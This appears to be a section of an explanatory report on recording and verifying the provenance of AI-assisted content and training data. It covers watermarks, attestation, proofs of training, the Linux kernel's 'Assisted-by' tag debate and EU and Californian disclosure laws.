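Plain text is the hardest case because it can't carry metadata, so the code accepts a single mark for it. According to DLA Piper, text watermarks are less reliable in short passages, and providers may limit the detection tool to verified experts. Ben's examples are short pieces of plain text, so he may be unable to confirm that an AI provider's model wrote one of them, even if the provider follows the code exactly.

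Companies that sign the code also promise to keep existing metadata when their systems transform a file, as far as technically feasible, but the code only encourages online platforms to preserve metadata. IPTC (2026) notes that checkers currently have to try each provider's watermark detector, and that signatories must offer a shared solution by 2 February 2027. Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) says it is unclear who would be liable if someone removed the marks from a deepfake and spread it.

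Microsoft (2026) uses three marks on AI-generated text in its Office programs, partly because C2PA doesn't yet support documents that several people edit at once. Files that its assistant Copilot creates can have a C2PA manifest, but the manifest may not survive the first edit. Microsoft therefore adds to the file's metadata its own marker that stays in place when people edit the file in its programs. The third mark is a watermark that the underlying model puts in the text.

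Microsoft's marker means only that AI helped create or edit something in the file, and Microsoft warns that its marks are not "a record of who wrote each part". Rewriting the text or converting the file can remove these marks. If a writer sends Ben a Word document and he saves it as plain text, he loses the manifest and the marker, so he should copy their contents into his own record first.

Ben may also find conflicting marks, such as a watermark in an example signed as human-made. *Beyond "AI-Generated" Labels* (Germani and Spitale, 2026) cites studies in which researchers forged watermarks on human work, and others in which they removed genuine ones. The writer may also have quoted a model or used one to polish a draft. The watermark therefore gives Ben a reason to ask, but it doesn't prove that the writer lied.

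### Hardware attestation

Hardware attestation lets a reader check which program ran on someone else's computer. A protected part of the chip hashes the program as it loads and signs the hash with a key that the program can't read. If Ben has published his training script, a reader can compare its hash with the signed one. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes this approach as fast but dependent on trusting the chip's maker and the protected part to work properly.

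Attestation does not show whether the program's inputs were falsified. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) makes a similar point about certificates for running services, which authenticate "the container and not the content". Ben's genuine script could read a file full of false labels and train on it without any error.

The TanStack case also shows why code running in a build must not be able to reach the signing key. The attackers' code ran inside the build and took a credential from its memory, which let it sign as TanStack. SLSA's stricter level for build services forbids such access and also stops one build from tampering with another's cache. According to SLSA, a service meeting those rules would have blocked the attack. But it would still issue a valid record for harmful code that the project's own developers had approved.

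### Proofs of training

For ordinary software, an independent team can sometimes rebuild a program from its source code and compare the result with the original file. This check rarely works for trained models. Huynh and Hardouin point out that randomness in hardware and software makes it practically impossible to reproduce a model's exact weights, and that repeating a large run would often cost too much. Proofs of training are meant to show, without repeating the full run, that particular data and code produced particular weights.

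*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) traces the idea to proof-of-learning, in which the trainer keeps evidence of the whole path to the final weights. The trainer saves checkpoints and records which batches came between them. A verifier then picks some stretches at random, reruns each from its starting checkpoint and compares the result with the next one, allowing for small hardware differences. If k steps are false and the verifier replays each step with probability p, the chance of missing all of them is

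(1 − p)ᵏ.

At p = 5%, a trainer with 100 false steps escapes detection only 0.6% of the time, but one with a single false step escapes 95% of the time. In Ben's 20-step run, one false step is enough to add 50 undeclared examples, so a verifier should replay all 20 steps, which is practical for such a short run.

Saving the training state also takes storage space. A model with 7 billion weights, plus the two running averages that a standard optimizer keeps for each weight, takes about 84 gigabytes at four bytes per number. Saving a copy after each of Ben's 20 steps would take about 1.7 terabytes.

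Proof-of-training-data focuses on which data went into training. One statistical version uses the fact that a model temporarily does unusually well on text it has just seen, so a tester can check whether each checkpoint does unusually well on the batches that supposedly came just before it. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, object that this method is poor at detecting additions, because the declared batches can leave the expected traces even if the developer also trained on something else.

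#### A signed log with random replays

Liu and Sharma's method keeps a signed log of every training step. Each entry includes a hash of the batch and short fingerprints of the weights and the optimizer's state before and after the step. The fingerprints at the end of one step must match those at the start of the next, so nobody can insert an extra update between them without causing a mismatch. The system also replays randomly chosen steps to check that the declared code gives the logged result.

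The system fingerprints the weights quickly by multiplying each weight matrix θ by a fixed matrix Q with far fewer columns, then hashing the product θQ. Suppose θ has 4,096 columns and Q has 41. Because Q is chosen at random, any 41 of its rows are almost certainly linearly independent, so a change to one row of θ can leave θQ unchanged only if it affects at least 42 weights in that row. Small, targeted tampering therefore changes the fingerprint, and widespread tampering during a step is easier to catch by replaying the step.

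Anyone with the log can ask whether a given piece of text was in the training data. In tests on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights, training with the method took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory on the largest model. The replays run on the trainer's own machine, which is the method's weak point. Liu and Sharma's formal proof assumes cryptographically secure attestation of the checking program. Their fast version instead relies on disguising that program's code, and they assume that the trainer can't copy, alter or imitate it.

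#### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a verifier check that the trainer carried out a computation correctly, without trusting the trainer's machine or seeing the private data or weights. To make one, the trainer rewrites every operation of a training step as equations over whole numbers, commits to all the values involved, and answers random challenges that a false set of values would almost certainly fail.

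Xia and colleagues report that proving one adapter training step takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion weights, roughly a thousand times as long as the step itself. The trainer has to account for every intermediate value, which adds up to about 2.9 terabytes of memory per step for a model with 7 billion weights. This fits on a single processor only because the software handles one layer at a time.

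At that speed, Ben could prove a 20-step adapter run in about 40 to 80 minutes. Even at two minutes each, a million such steps would take nearly four years on one processor, and steps that train all the weights would take longer.

Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, call proofs of the full process "prohibitively expensive" for large language models and prove something easier. The trainer commits to the finished weights, an auditor chooses test texts, and the trainer proves how well the model scores on them. The cost doesn't depend on the length of the training run, but the proof also contains no information about which data the trainer used. These were the main results:

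| Method | What it checks | Reported cost | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed log with random replays | Data and code of each step, some by replay | Up to 1.19 times the training time | 2 billion weights |
| Zero-knowledge proof of adapter training | Every calculation in a step | 2–4 minutes per step | 13 billion weights |
| Zero-knowledge proof of a test result | The finished model's score | 41–131 seconds for the operations covered | 13 billion weights |

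As of 2026, a developer can prove a short fine-tuning run, or log the full training of a small model if readers accept some assumptions about software. Neither method has been shown to work on the largest current models.

A developer could also use a proof to answer questions about labels. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system in which a developer first commits to the dataset and weights and proves that training on that dataset produced those weights. Auditors can later request the result of a calculation on the hidden data. Ben could use such a system to prove that his file has 600 rows labelled "human-made" without showing anyone the rows. But the proof wouldn't check whether the labels are true, so it would be just as valid if a model had written all 600 rows.

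### Did a person type it?

Every protection described so far starts with a statement that a person or device has already made. If a writer copies an answer from a chatbot and signs it as her own, the hash still matches, the signature is valid, the log preserves the statement, and the training proof covers the right file. No signature can show that a person, rather than a model, wrote the text. Cameras would have the same problem even without the fault in Nikon's, because a secure camera can still photograph a screen.

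One safeguard is to record the writing as it happens. An editor could log every keystroke, pause and deletion, then sign the log along with the finished text. This would catch someone who pastes in a whole answer, and the false starts of a real draft would be some evidence of human work. But a writer can read a model's answer from a second screen and type it out, and the log would accurately record a person typing. Software can also imitate keystrokes. A trusted keyboard might prevent that, but it can't detect that someone is copying from another screen.

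Keystroke capture makes cheating slower. If Ben's 600 human-made examples have 100 words each, retyping them at 40 words a minute takes 25 hours. But capture is unfair to some honest people, such as writers who draft on paper or dictate, and a full keystroke log intrudes on writers' privacy.

Because a signature identifies who made a false statement, Ben could also write a penalty for lying into his contracts. If a writer gains G by lying and Ben detects the lie with probability q, the penalty has to exceed G/q to remove the incentive. For a gain of $10 per example and a 1% chance of detection, that is more than $1,000 per example. Few writers would sign such a contract, especially since a detector can wrongly flag an honest writer's work. The AI Act sets much larger fines for breaches of its transparency duties, up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover according to DLA Piper. But those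 duties cover AI providers and certain published content, so a writer who privately sold Ben a model's answer as her own would probably fall outside them.

Germani and Spitale would rather have authors explain how they used AI and take responsibility for the result. Such an explanation gives readers more useful information than a watermark, particularly about who checked the facts, but it depends entirely on the author's honesty.

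Ben is more likely to detect false labels if he does spot checks. He might ask writers for their notes, question them about their choices or have them write a few new examples under supervision. If 30 of his 600 "human-made" labels are false and he checks 50 at random, the chance that his sample includes at least one false label is about 93%. If he recognises only half of the false labels he checks, his chance of finding at least one falls to a little over 70%.

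The same approach works better for claims about models, because a lineage test can compare a model's weights with those of its supposed parent. But a writer who has studied a model's answer may be able to discuss it as convincingly as an answer she wrote herself. Spot checks can help Ben decide which writers to keep hiring, but he still has to rely on the writers' word for the 550 examples he didn't check.

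## How detailed an edit history should be

Ben's spot checks would be easier if he had his writers' notes and drafts. He could go further and keep every prompt, draft and edit behind all 1,000 examples. The argument for recording everything has three premises:

1. Nobody can foresee what later users will want to know.
2. Storage is cheap.
3. A record that nobody uses does no harm.

### Uses that nobody planned

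There is good evidence that people find new uses for old records. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, adds the line "Co-Authored-By: Claude" to every commit (a saved set of changes in Git) it makes. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) used that line to find 7.8 million commits by 185,517 people and study developers and programming languages. Anthropic presumably didn't choose the wording with this study in mind.

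In *Provenance Design and Evolution in a Production ML Library*, Pocock, Wonsil and colleagues describe a machine learning library that records each model's data sources, transformations and settings without any action from the user. They later used these records to fix bugs in old models automatically and to debug models that other groups had built.

But neither project needed a complete history. The study of developers relied on one short line and used the model's version only for description. Pocock and colleagues had to balance the accuracy of their records against the records' size and developers' flexibility.

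Nobody can record everything, since an online service may hide some of a model's instructions from its users. Someone always has to choose what to record, which is hard to do well without some idea of what the record is for.

### What a billion records cost

Suppose that a short label takes 200 bytes and a saved conversation takes 20 kilobytes. The table assumes a storage price of $20 per terabyte per month and a disk that reads 500 megabytes per second:

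| | Label for each item | Conversation for each item |
|---|---|---|
| Ben's 1,000 examples | 200 kilobytes | 20 megabytes |
| A billion training items | 200 gigabytes | 20 terabytes |
| Monthly storage for the billion | $4 | $400 |
| Time for one disk to read the billion | about 7 minutes | about 11 hours |

A company that can afford to train a large model can easily afford to store 20 terabytes of conversations. But if the average item has 4 kilobytes of text, the billion items take up only 4 terabytes, a fifth as much as the conversations behind them.

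Storage is usually the smallest burden of keeping a detailed edit history. Someone also has to create the records, and if a writer spent one minute per example filling in a form, Ben's project would take about 17 more hours. Software can record the edits instead, but only if every tool supports it. *Visible Adoption, Untracked Contribution* (2026) examined three cohorts of student programming projects. Some students named their AI tools in a project's README, its introductory text file, but none of the commits had a machine-written co-author line, so a reader could learn that a student had used an AI tool but not where in the project.

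Records also need upkeep. An Agent Trace entry can link to the conversation that produced some code, but the link is useless once the company hosting the conversation deletes it. Developers often squash several commits into one before adding them to a project, and Morrison (2026) warns in *Identity-Attributed Git Commits via Tier-Structured Trailers* that squashing can silently drop the lines naming contributors. The study of Claude's commits had to discard 1.6 million that lacked an author's login, mostly because of bots and squashing.

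Conversations are also harder to search than records with fixed fields. A program can find every record whose model field contains an exact name. In a billion conversations, the same information might appear in many forms or only be implied, so someone would have to run another model over the whole archive to extract it.

The claim that an unused record does no harm is the weakest of the three. A stored conversation can expose private information or trade secrets even if its owner never opens it. A public label can also affect how people treat the work and the person who labelled it. Linux developers raised both the usefulness of detailed labels and their side effects in a July 2026 dispute.

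### The Linux kernel debate

The kernel is the core of the Linux operating system. Contributors send in proposed changes, called patches, and maintainers review them and add the accepted ones to a permanent Git history. By July 2026, the kernel's rules had for several months asked contributors who used AI to add a line to the patch's description. The format and the official example were:

```
Assisted-by: AGENT_NAME:MODEL_VERSION [TOOL1] [TOOL2]
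Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus coccinelle sparse
```

Coccinelle and sparse are programs for analysing code. The rules gave one reason for the line, that it helps track the changing role of AI in kernel development.

Christian Brauner (2026) asked in a patch on 1 July, titled *coding-assistants: simplify attribution*, why kernel contributors needed to name the assistant they had used. He complained that the kernel's history had started to work "a bit like a free advertising platform" for AI companies. He would have preferred to have no disclosure rule, because most people outside the core group ignored the existing one and it raised unsettled legal questions. As a compromise, he proposed shortening the line to `Assisted-by: LLM`.

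The complaint about advertising had come up a year earlier, in July 2025, when Sasha Levin (2025) discussed one of his own patches, which named Claude as a co-developer. Jakub Kicinski objected that the label mattered only during review and was free advertising afterwards (quoted in Gilbert 2025). He suggested putting it in the part of a patch that Git discards when a maintainer accepts the change. Another developer wanted it in the permanent history, so that people would know what to blame if a pattern of bugs appeared.

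#### Reasons for naming the model

Jonathan Corbet (2026), who manages the kernel's documentation, recalled two reasons for asking for the name. If a court ruled against a particular model in a copyright case, maintainers could find the commits it might have tainted. They could do the same if a model turned out to tend to produce a certain type of security fault. Corbet would not guess whether either use would prove worthwhile.

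Mark Brown (2026) remembered a different purpose, helping reviewers judge patches by the tools used to make them. He doubted that this worked, because differences between patches might come from the skill of the person using the tool. Theodore Ts'o said that some developers use unreleased models whose names are secret, and that the program running the model can matter as much as the model. In reply, Mauro Carvalho Chehab (2026) compared the tag to crediting a compiler or a search engine. He cared only whether a patch passed his review, and thought that bad AI patches were usually easy to recognise from their literary descriptions and needless rewrites.

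Corbet's recall argument depends on how many people comply with the tagging rule. He counted 706 tagged commits in the first test version of Linux 7.2, about 5% of the total, which implies roughly 14,000 commits. If AI helped with 30% of them, or 4,200, the tags would cover only about one in six of the AI-assisted commits, and a search for a faulty model's work would miss most of it. Some contributors may not have known about the rule, since the main guide to submitting patches didn't mention it when Corbet proposed adding a pointer.

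Some maintainers were also removing the information. Kicinski had a script that stripped the tags from networking patches, and Brauner had been changing them to "LLM".

#### Reasons for keeping a simpler tag

On 2 July, Jeff Layton proposed dropping the requirement altogether. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, objected that the tag was already useful in his parts of the kernel. In an exchange that Jori Koolstra (2026) quotes, Kroah-Hartman wrote that he didn't care if contributors made up a name, because he only wanted to know whether someone had used a model so that he could review the patch accordingly. Layton (2026) asked what Kroah-Hartman would do differently with such a patch, because the intended use should determine what information the kernel project collects.

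Lorenzo Stoakes (2026) argued that reviewers need to see quickly whether a weak series of patches is wholly generated, because models can produce far more code than reviewers have time to read. He conceded that people would lie, but reported that many contributors to his part of the kernel did label their work. He agreed with David Hildenbrand that how much a contributor used AI mattered more than the model's name. Hildenbrand's suggested notes ranged from "translate commit message" to an admission that the model had done everything and the contributor understood none of it.

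This use ends with the review, and Brauner asked why the information then had to stay in the permanent history. He suggested letting each part of the kernel set its own rules. Layton thought a cover letter, which introduces a series of patches, would have room for more nuance. Stoakes answered that people can spot and search for a standard tag far more easily than a vague paragraph.

#### The outcome

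Brauner believed that most participants favoured removing the rule, but his compromise won. Corbet posted it again on 22 July, nervous about setting policy without a consensus. He asked the kernel's technical advisory board whether it agreed, and maintainers whether the shorter tag would end the stripping. Several developers approved, and the change entered the kernel in August. The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* now specifies `Assisted-by: LLM`, followed by the names of any specialised analysis tools. The tools in the official example are free software, so the advertising objection hardly applies to them.

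The shorter tag is about as useful to reviewers as the old one, but it leaves out the model's name, even when the contributor would gladly have given it. If a court later rules against one model, maintainers will be able to list the patches that people labelled as AI-assisted, but not the ones that model helped write.

The remaining tag has not led to much public counting either. TNW's *Torvalds joked that AI made Linux 7.3-rc2 this big, and nobody checked* noted in September that anyone could count the tags in that test version, but nobody had published a number. A count would be too low, because people can leave the tag out. TNW also reports that Debian, which distributes a Linux-based operating system, voted in August to make disclosure optional.

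Other projects also seem to think that disclosure belongs mainly in the review. *We Permit the Use of AI, but ...* (2026) examined 281 AI policies of popular open-source projects and found that 48.8% require disclosure. Descriptions of proposed changes make up 64.7% of the places these policies name for disclosure, and commit messages make up 26.7%. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) found a sharper contrast between the two places in the instruction files that projects write for AI agents. Among projects with rules for commit messages, 7.4% forbid AI attribution there and 3.5% require it. In descriptions of proposed changes, more projects require disclosure than forbid it.

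### Spinellis's case for more detail

Diomidis Spinellis, a software engineering researcher, argued for far more detail that same month. His *Documenting AI-generated code commits* (2026) proposes fields for the tool, the model, a summary of the task, each prompt and response, the number of tokens and the AI's role. Ben's entry for a change to his training script might be:

```
AI-Tool: example-agent
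AI-Model: example-model-2.1
AI-Task: Handle examples that are too long
AI-Prompt-1: Make the script stop crashing on long examples
AI-Role: bug-fixing, code-generation
```

Suppose Ben finds a year later that the script has been silently skipping a dozen examples. The prompt shows that he asked the model only to stop the crashes, so the model probably added the skipping without being asked. He could then search for other changes the same model made in response to similar requests. Spinellis describes both uses, diagnosing a fault long after someone wrote the code and finding others with a similar cause. He adds that the records would let companies weigh the costs and benefits of AI and help teachers assess students' work.

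He also expects the records to guide code review, because people and AI systems make different kinds of mistakes. This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026) found that helping reviewers is the main reason projects give for requiring disclosure. However, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that AI-assisted changes were accepted significantly faster than others and with minimal feedback. Those changes may have been simpler, so the result doesn't show that reviewers were careless, but it gives no sign of extra scrutiny. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) leaves to future work the question of which evidence, including provenance traces and logs, improves review.

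In response to the complaint about clutter, Spinellis says developers can put the fields in Git notes, which are attached to a commit but separate from its message. But Git doesn't fetch notes by default when someone copies a project, so they are easier to lose.

His own example shows how fast a full record grows. Someone asks a model to add a small space below a title and then to increase it, and the model changes the space from 10 to 12 pixels. The session used about 52,000 tokens of input and output, not counting cached text. At four bytes per token, that is about 200 kilobytes, ten times the size assumed earlier for a conversation. A billion such sessions would take 200 terabytes.

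### Comparing the levels of detail

Four purposes recur in these arguments: tracing a fault to its cause, recalling everything from a bad model, giving credit, and auditing how a developer used AI. No level of detail serves all four:

| Level | What it helps with | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no flag | Choosing what to review; auditing the share of AI-assisted work, if people comply | A few bytes; no help in telling a small edit from a full draft |
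| Label per file | A rough audit; rough credit | A few bytes per file; one changed line can make a whole file "mixed" |
| Label per line | Tracing a fault to one edit; finer credit | Needs support from editing tools; later edits and moved lines break the link |
| Model's name and version | Recall; finding patterns of faults | Tens of bytes; can advertise a vendor or reveal an unreleased model |
| Full prompt and conversation | Telling a bad request from a bad answer; credit for ideas; a detailed audit | 20 kilobytes or far more; hard to search; may contain secrets |
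| Rejected alternatives | Auditing how someone selected the data | Several discarded answers for each one kept |

A more detailed history isn't always more useful. Recall requires the model's name, so a flag on a whole file is enough if it includes the name, and a label on every line is no use if it omits it. Rejected alternatives are useful mainly when someone suspects bias in the selection. If Ben keeps the best of ten answers, the nine others would show any consistent preference in his choices. At 2 kilobytes each, they add 18 kilobytes per example, nearly as much as the conversation.

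The kernel's choice would work poorly for training data. Kernel reviewers can read and test a patch, so they can look for faults without knowing which model wrote it. Every reader may miss hidden traits in training data, so a developer may need the generating model's name and system prompt to find the affected examples. Compliance is also easier when a developer generates the data, because a script can record the model every time.

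Generating items in bulk also reduces the space a detailed history needs. A developer who makes a billion items usually doesn't hold a separate conversation for each one. If 1,000 runs each produce a million items from one set of instructions, the developer can save the instructions once per run. At 20 kilobytes per set, they take 20 megabytes. Each item then needs only a 32-byte hash pointing to its run, which adds 32 gigabytes. This records the exact model and prompt for every item in less than 0.2% of the space that separate conversations would need.

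The saving is smaller for data that people edit one item at a time. Ben could keep short labels for all such items and full conversations for a random 1%. For a billion items, the sample and the labels would each take 200 gigabytes. Ben could use the sample to estimate how often editors accept a model's first suggestion, but he would have no conversation to consult for 99% of faulty items.

### Whether honest labels bring a penalty

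All of these levels depend on people's willingness to label their work, and a label can put them at a disadvantage. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises 13 preregistered experiments with more than 3,000 participants, in which disclosing AI use reduced trust. In another experiment, 565 participants rated the same paintings lower for beauty, novelty and meaning when they were labelled AI-generated. Even before language models, readers preferred news articles labelled as human-written to identical ones labelled as computer-written.

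The effect isn't universal. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) cites a study in which people with more positive attitudes to AI lost less trust. In *Know Your Author* (2026), labels did not reliably change readers' ratings of two short stories, though the experiment could have missed a small penalty. Readers did think that the stories labelled as AI-written had taken less time to write, and they tended to enjoy a story less when they thought this.

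The closest evidence to the kernel case is *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (2026). Reviewers who were used to AI rated code with or without an AI disclosure in the commit message, and the experiment detected no penalty for disclosure. Reviewers gave lower ratings to identical code when its author was described as junior. The disclosure presented the AI as a tool the author had used, so the result may not apply to code that an agent wrote alone.

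These experiments suggest that Ben's writers have more to fear from a label than a programmer does at a company where everyone uses AI. Even a small penalty matters if it falls only on honest people. Suppose 400 of 1,000 patches involve AI, but contributors disclose this for only 100. A maintainer who gives extra scrutiny only to labelled patches places the whole burden on the honest contributors and misses the other 300, three-quarters of the AI-assisted work. Morrison accepts this limit in his proposal for labelling commits, which he describes as "the truthful path for honest committers".

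Low rates of labelling don't prove that people are hiding anything, though. *The AI Attribution Paradox* (2025) examined 14,300 commits and found explicit attribution in 80.5% of those linked to Claude, but only 12.2% for ChatGPT and 8.6% for Cursor. Claude Code adds an attribution line automatically, so the gap may reflect the tools' defaults more than their users' honesty. One person's habits can also dominate a count. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) reports that half of one project's commits in 2026 had a disclosure, and that a single maintainer made 1,107 of those 1,145 commits.

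Automatic labels seem fairer than voluntary ones because they don't single out the most scrupulous people. They work only if users can't easily disable them, and the projects that tell their agents to omit attribution show that some users want to turn them off.

### When the label fits nearly everything

In the kernel debate, Boris Burkov (2026) asked how much help from a model should count as assistance. He listed seven cases, from having a model write the whole patch in one attempt to learning something from the AI summary above web search results. He used the tag when a model had written the code, whether or not he had reviewed every line. He left it out when he had used a model only to explore designs, find a bug or review his own patch. He thought that tagging those cases too would put the tag on nearly every patch and make it meaningless.

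Even the narrow definition now covers most of the work at some companies. Infobae (2026), in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*, reported this figure from a securities filing. If a share p of changes has the label, the average information it gives about a change is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

A label for AI-written changes gives an average of 1 bit of information per change when half of the changes have it, 0.47 bits when 90% do and 0.08 bits when 99% do. Labelling the human-written minority instead would take less effort but give the same information. Readers could also mistake human work that was left unlabelled for AI output.

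A finer label can recover the lost information. Suppose that 10% of changes are human-written and the rest are split equally among three groups: model drafts that nobody changed, model drafts that a person revised, and human drafts that a model revised. A label with these four values carries about 1.9 bits per change, four times as much as the yes-or-no flag. The open-source project picoclaw already asks contributors to choose one of three levels of AI involvement. Konstantin Ryabitsev, another kernel developer, has set up his coding agent to list its tasks, as in `Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]`.

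Software can record the model's exact version consistently, whereas people may disagree about which value fits a borderline case. If Claude writes nearly all of a company's code, the label "AI" would hardly narrow a search for the source of a fault, but engineers could use the version to find the changes made by one faulty release.

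## Who should be able to see the record

A developer who keeps a detailed record doesn't have to publish it. Ben could store the model version and prompt behind each of his AI-generated examples and show them to nobody, to one auditor or to everyone. People with competing interests will disagree about which of these is right.

Rights holders, such as illustrators and publishers, want to know whether someone trained a model on their work. A lawsuit can force an answer, but the answer may not be convincing. In a copyright case against Meta, the company disclosed that it had trained on nine magazine issues from a 17-year period. The judge said the chance that it had used only those nine "seems rather fanciful to me", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*.

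Auditors want evidence they can check for themselves. Downstream developers, who build on someone else's model, want its licence terms and the names of any teacher models. Competitors would like the whole recipe, including the prompts behind the synthetic data, so the company that paid to develop it has a reason to keep it secret. Contributors may also disagree about whether they want to be named. Ana may want public credit for her 600 examples, while another writer may not want anyone to know that she writes for AI companies.

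### What EU and Californian law require

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, such as large language models, to publish "a sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training". This duty is separate from the EU's rules on labelling published content. Providers must use the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). Under a recital of the Act quoted in the notice, the summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed", partly to protect trade secrets.

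Section 2.5 of the template covers synthetic data that a provider creates, or has someone create, "for training the model directly on the outputs of another AI model". The provider must name each general-purpose model on the market that generated the data. A more general description is enough for other models, including the provider's own unreleased ones. The section explicitly includes distillation and AI feedback in reinforcement learning. It therefore covers the case in which a student model picked up a watermark from numerical scores alone, and a company that distilled a competitor's public model would have to name that model.

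The section excludes "the use of AI models to clean or enrich data", for example by writing descriptions of images. Ben's 100 AI-edited examples may or may not be excluded, depending on whether a model's rewrite of a human draft counts as cleaning. If it does, the summary would leave out the kind of text that passed on a preference for dolphins in Gisler and colleagues' experiment. Synthetic data from a public dataset is also reported elsewhere in the template. For a large public dataset, the provider only has to give a name and a link, so readers have to find out whether a model wrote it.

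California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires a "high-level summary" on 12 topics. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists them, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, whether the data contains personal information or protected works, and whether the developer used synthetic data. The law has no minimum company size, and it covers fine-tuning that materially changes how a model performs, so Ben would probably have to post a summary if he offered his chat model to Californians. In the EU, his training run is probably too short to make him a provider. If it did make him one, his summary would cover only his own 1,000 examples and name the base model.

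The table compares the two sets of requirements, assuming that both applied to Ben:

| In Ben's record | EU template | California's AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| A model generated 300 examples | Yes | Yes, as a statement that he used synthetic data |
| Which model it was | Yes, if it is on the market | No |
| A model edited 100 human drafts | Unclear | Whether and why he processed the data |
| People wrote 600 examples | A general description | Sources or owners of the data |
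| The shares of 60%, 30% and 10% | No | No |
| The prompts he gave the model | No | No |

Neither law would give another developer enough information to test for hidden traits, because the test requires the teacher model's exact version and full system prompt. The laws also don't require providers to disclose what share of the data is synthetic, so a provider gives the same answer whether it is 1% or 90%.

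### What the published summaries contain

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) names three teacher models for the company's flagship model. OpenAI generated synthetic data with its own models, "including GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4", and with specialised internal and third-party models that it didn't name. A developer choosing between teacher models can learn something from those names, but the word "including" means there may be others. The template also requires a list of the top 10% of crawled domain names, ranked by how much content the provider took from each. OpenAI instead described types of site, such as legal and government resources.

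In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) developed a way to grade these documents on 242 points. In January 2026, they could find only four summaries and one similar document from Microsoft, and none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. On 2 August, the Commission gained the power to inspect models, restrict access to them and fine providers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The researchers' group had found 39 summaries by 7 August and 80 by early December.

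The threat of fines seems to have led providers to publish more summaries, but with little detail. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) gave average grades of about C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness, meaning whether a rights holder could act on the information. No provider had listed the specific websites it crawled. The December grades in the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* are C+ and D+ for GPT-6 Astra and C and D+ for Claude Opus 5. In its notes on the latter, *Claude Opus 5*, the lab points out that Anthropic did not list the models that generated its synthetic data. The best grades went to smaller developers such as Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative.

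The group also lists 46 models that it thinks need a summary but couldn't find one for. Some of these summaries may exist, since providers publish them in many different places. Providers of models released before August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to publish a summary, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), so those models don't belong on such a list yet.

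A high grade shows how well a provider filled in the template, not whether the answers are true. Bria AI, for example, earned high marks for a short document because it stated that it trained only on licensed data, for which the template requires few details. Maynard, in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, notes that nobody audits the answers. The reported sizes also reveal little, because text has only three size bands. Hugging Face's model with 3 billion weights is in the same top band, over 10 trillion tokens, as Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

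### The decisions a summary leaves out

Even a complete list of a dataset's contents would omit how the developer chose them. Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that knowing what is in a dataset does little to explain why it is there or how anyone could contest it. For instance, outsiders don't know how AI companies' own web crawlers prioritise pages. Research on crawlers suggests that such prioritisation can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites run by institutions. Orr also objects that developers tend to document a dataset afterwards as a clean sequence of steps, although they built it through improvised decisions that could have gone differently.

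Ben, for example, could truthfully disclose the model, the number of examples and their subjects without mentioning that he always kept the shortest of ten answers.

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares training-data summaries to nutrition labels on food and argues that lawmakers have paid too little attention to research on which disclosures work.

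Requiring developers to explain their reasons would not fully answer Orr, because a stated reason is harder to check than a list of contents. Ben could say that he chose short answers for clarity when he had really been in a hurry. Filtering code and rejected answers, saved at the time, would be better evidence. But these are among the things a competitor would most like to see, so a rule requiring developers to publish them would face stronger objections than the present laws do.

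### xAI's challenge in California

xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, has already taken those objections to court. It sued to overturn AB 2013 on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect, according to Goodwin (2026). The company makes two main arguments and also says that the law is too vague.

xAI's first argument is that California is forcing it to speak about how it builds Grok, in breach of the First Amendment. It wants the courts to apply strict scrutiny, which would require California to show that the rule serves a compelling interest and is closely fitted to it. Its second argument is that forced disclosure would unconstitutionally take its trade secrets, which US law treats as a kind of property. xAI says rivals could learn what data to collect from even a partial list of sources.

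California replies that a less demanding test applies because the summaries are factual information about a product. It says they help people compare AI systems and see where biases might come from. Its lawyers add that the law requires only high-level descriptions, and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to publish.

On 4 March 2026, District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law temporarily. On the early evidence, he considered the summaries likely to be commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny, a test that generally requires an important public interest and a reasonable fit between the law and that interest. He found that xAI hadn't shown it was likely to win. A federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, heard xAI's appeal on 18 November, and Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. Popular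 AI reports that the court had not published a decision by 28 November. AB 2013 remains in force. The appeal concerns only the temporary block, so a ruling will not settle whether the law is constitutional.

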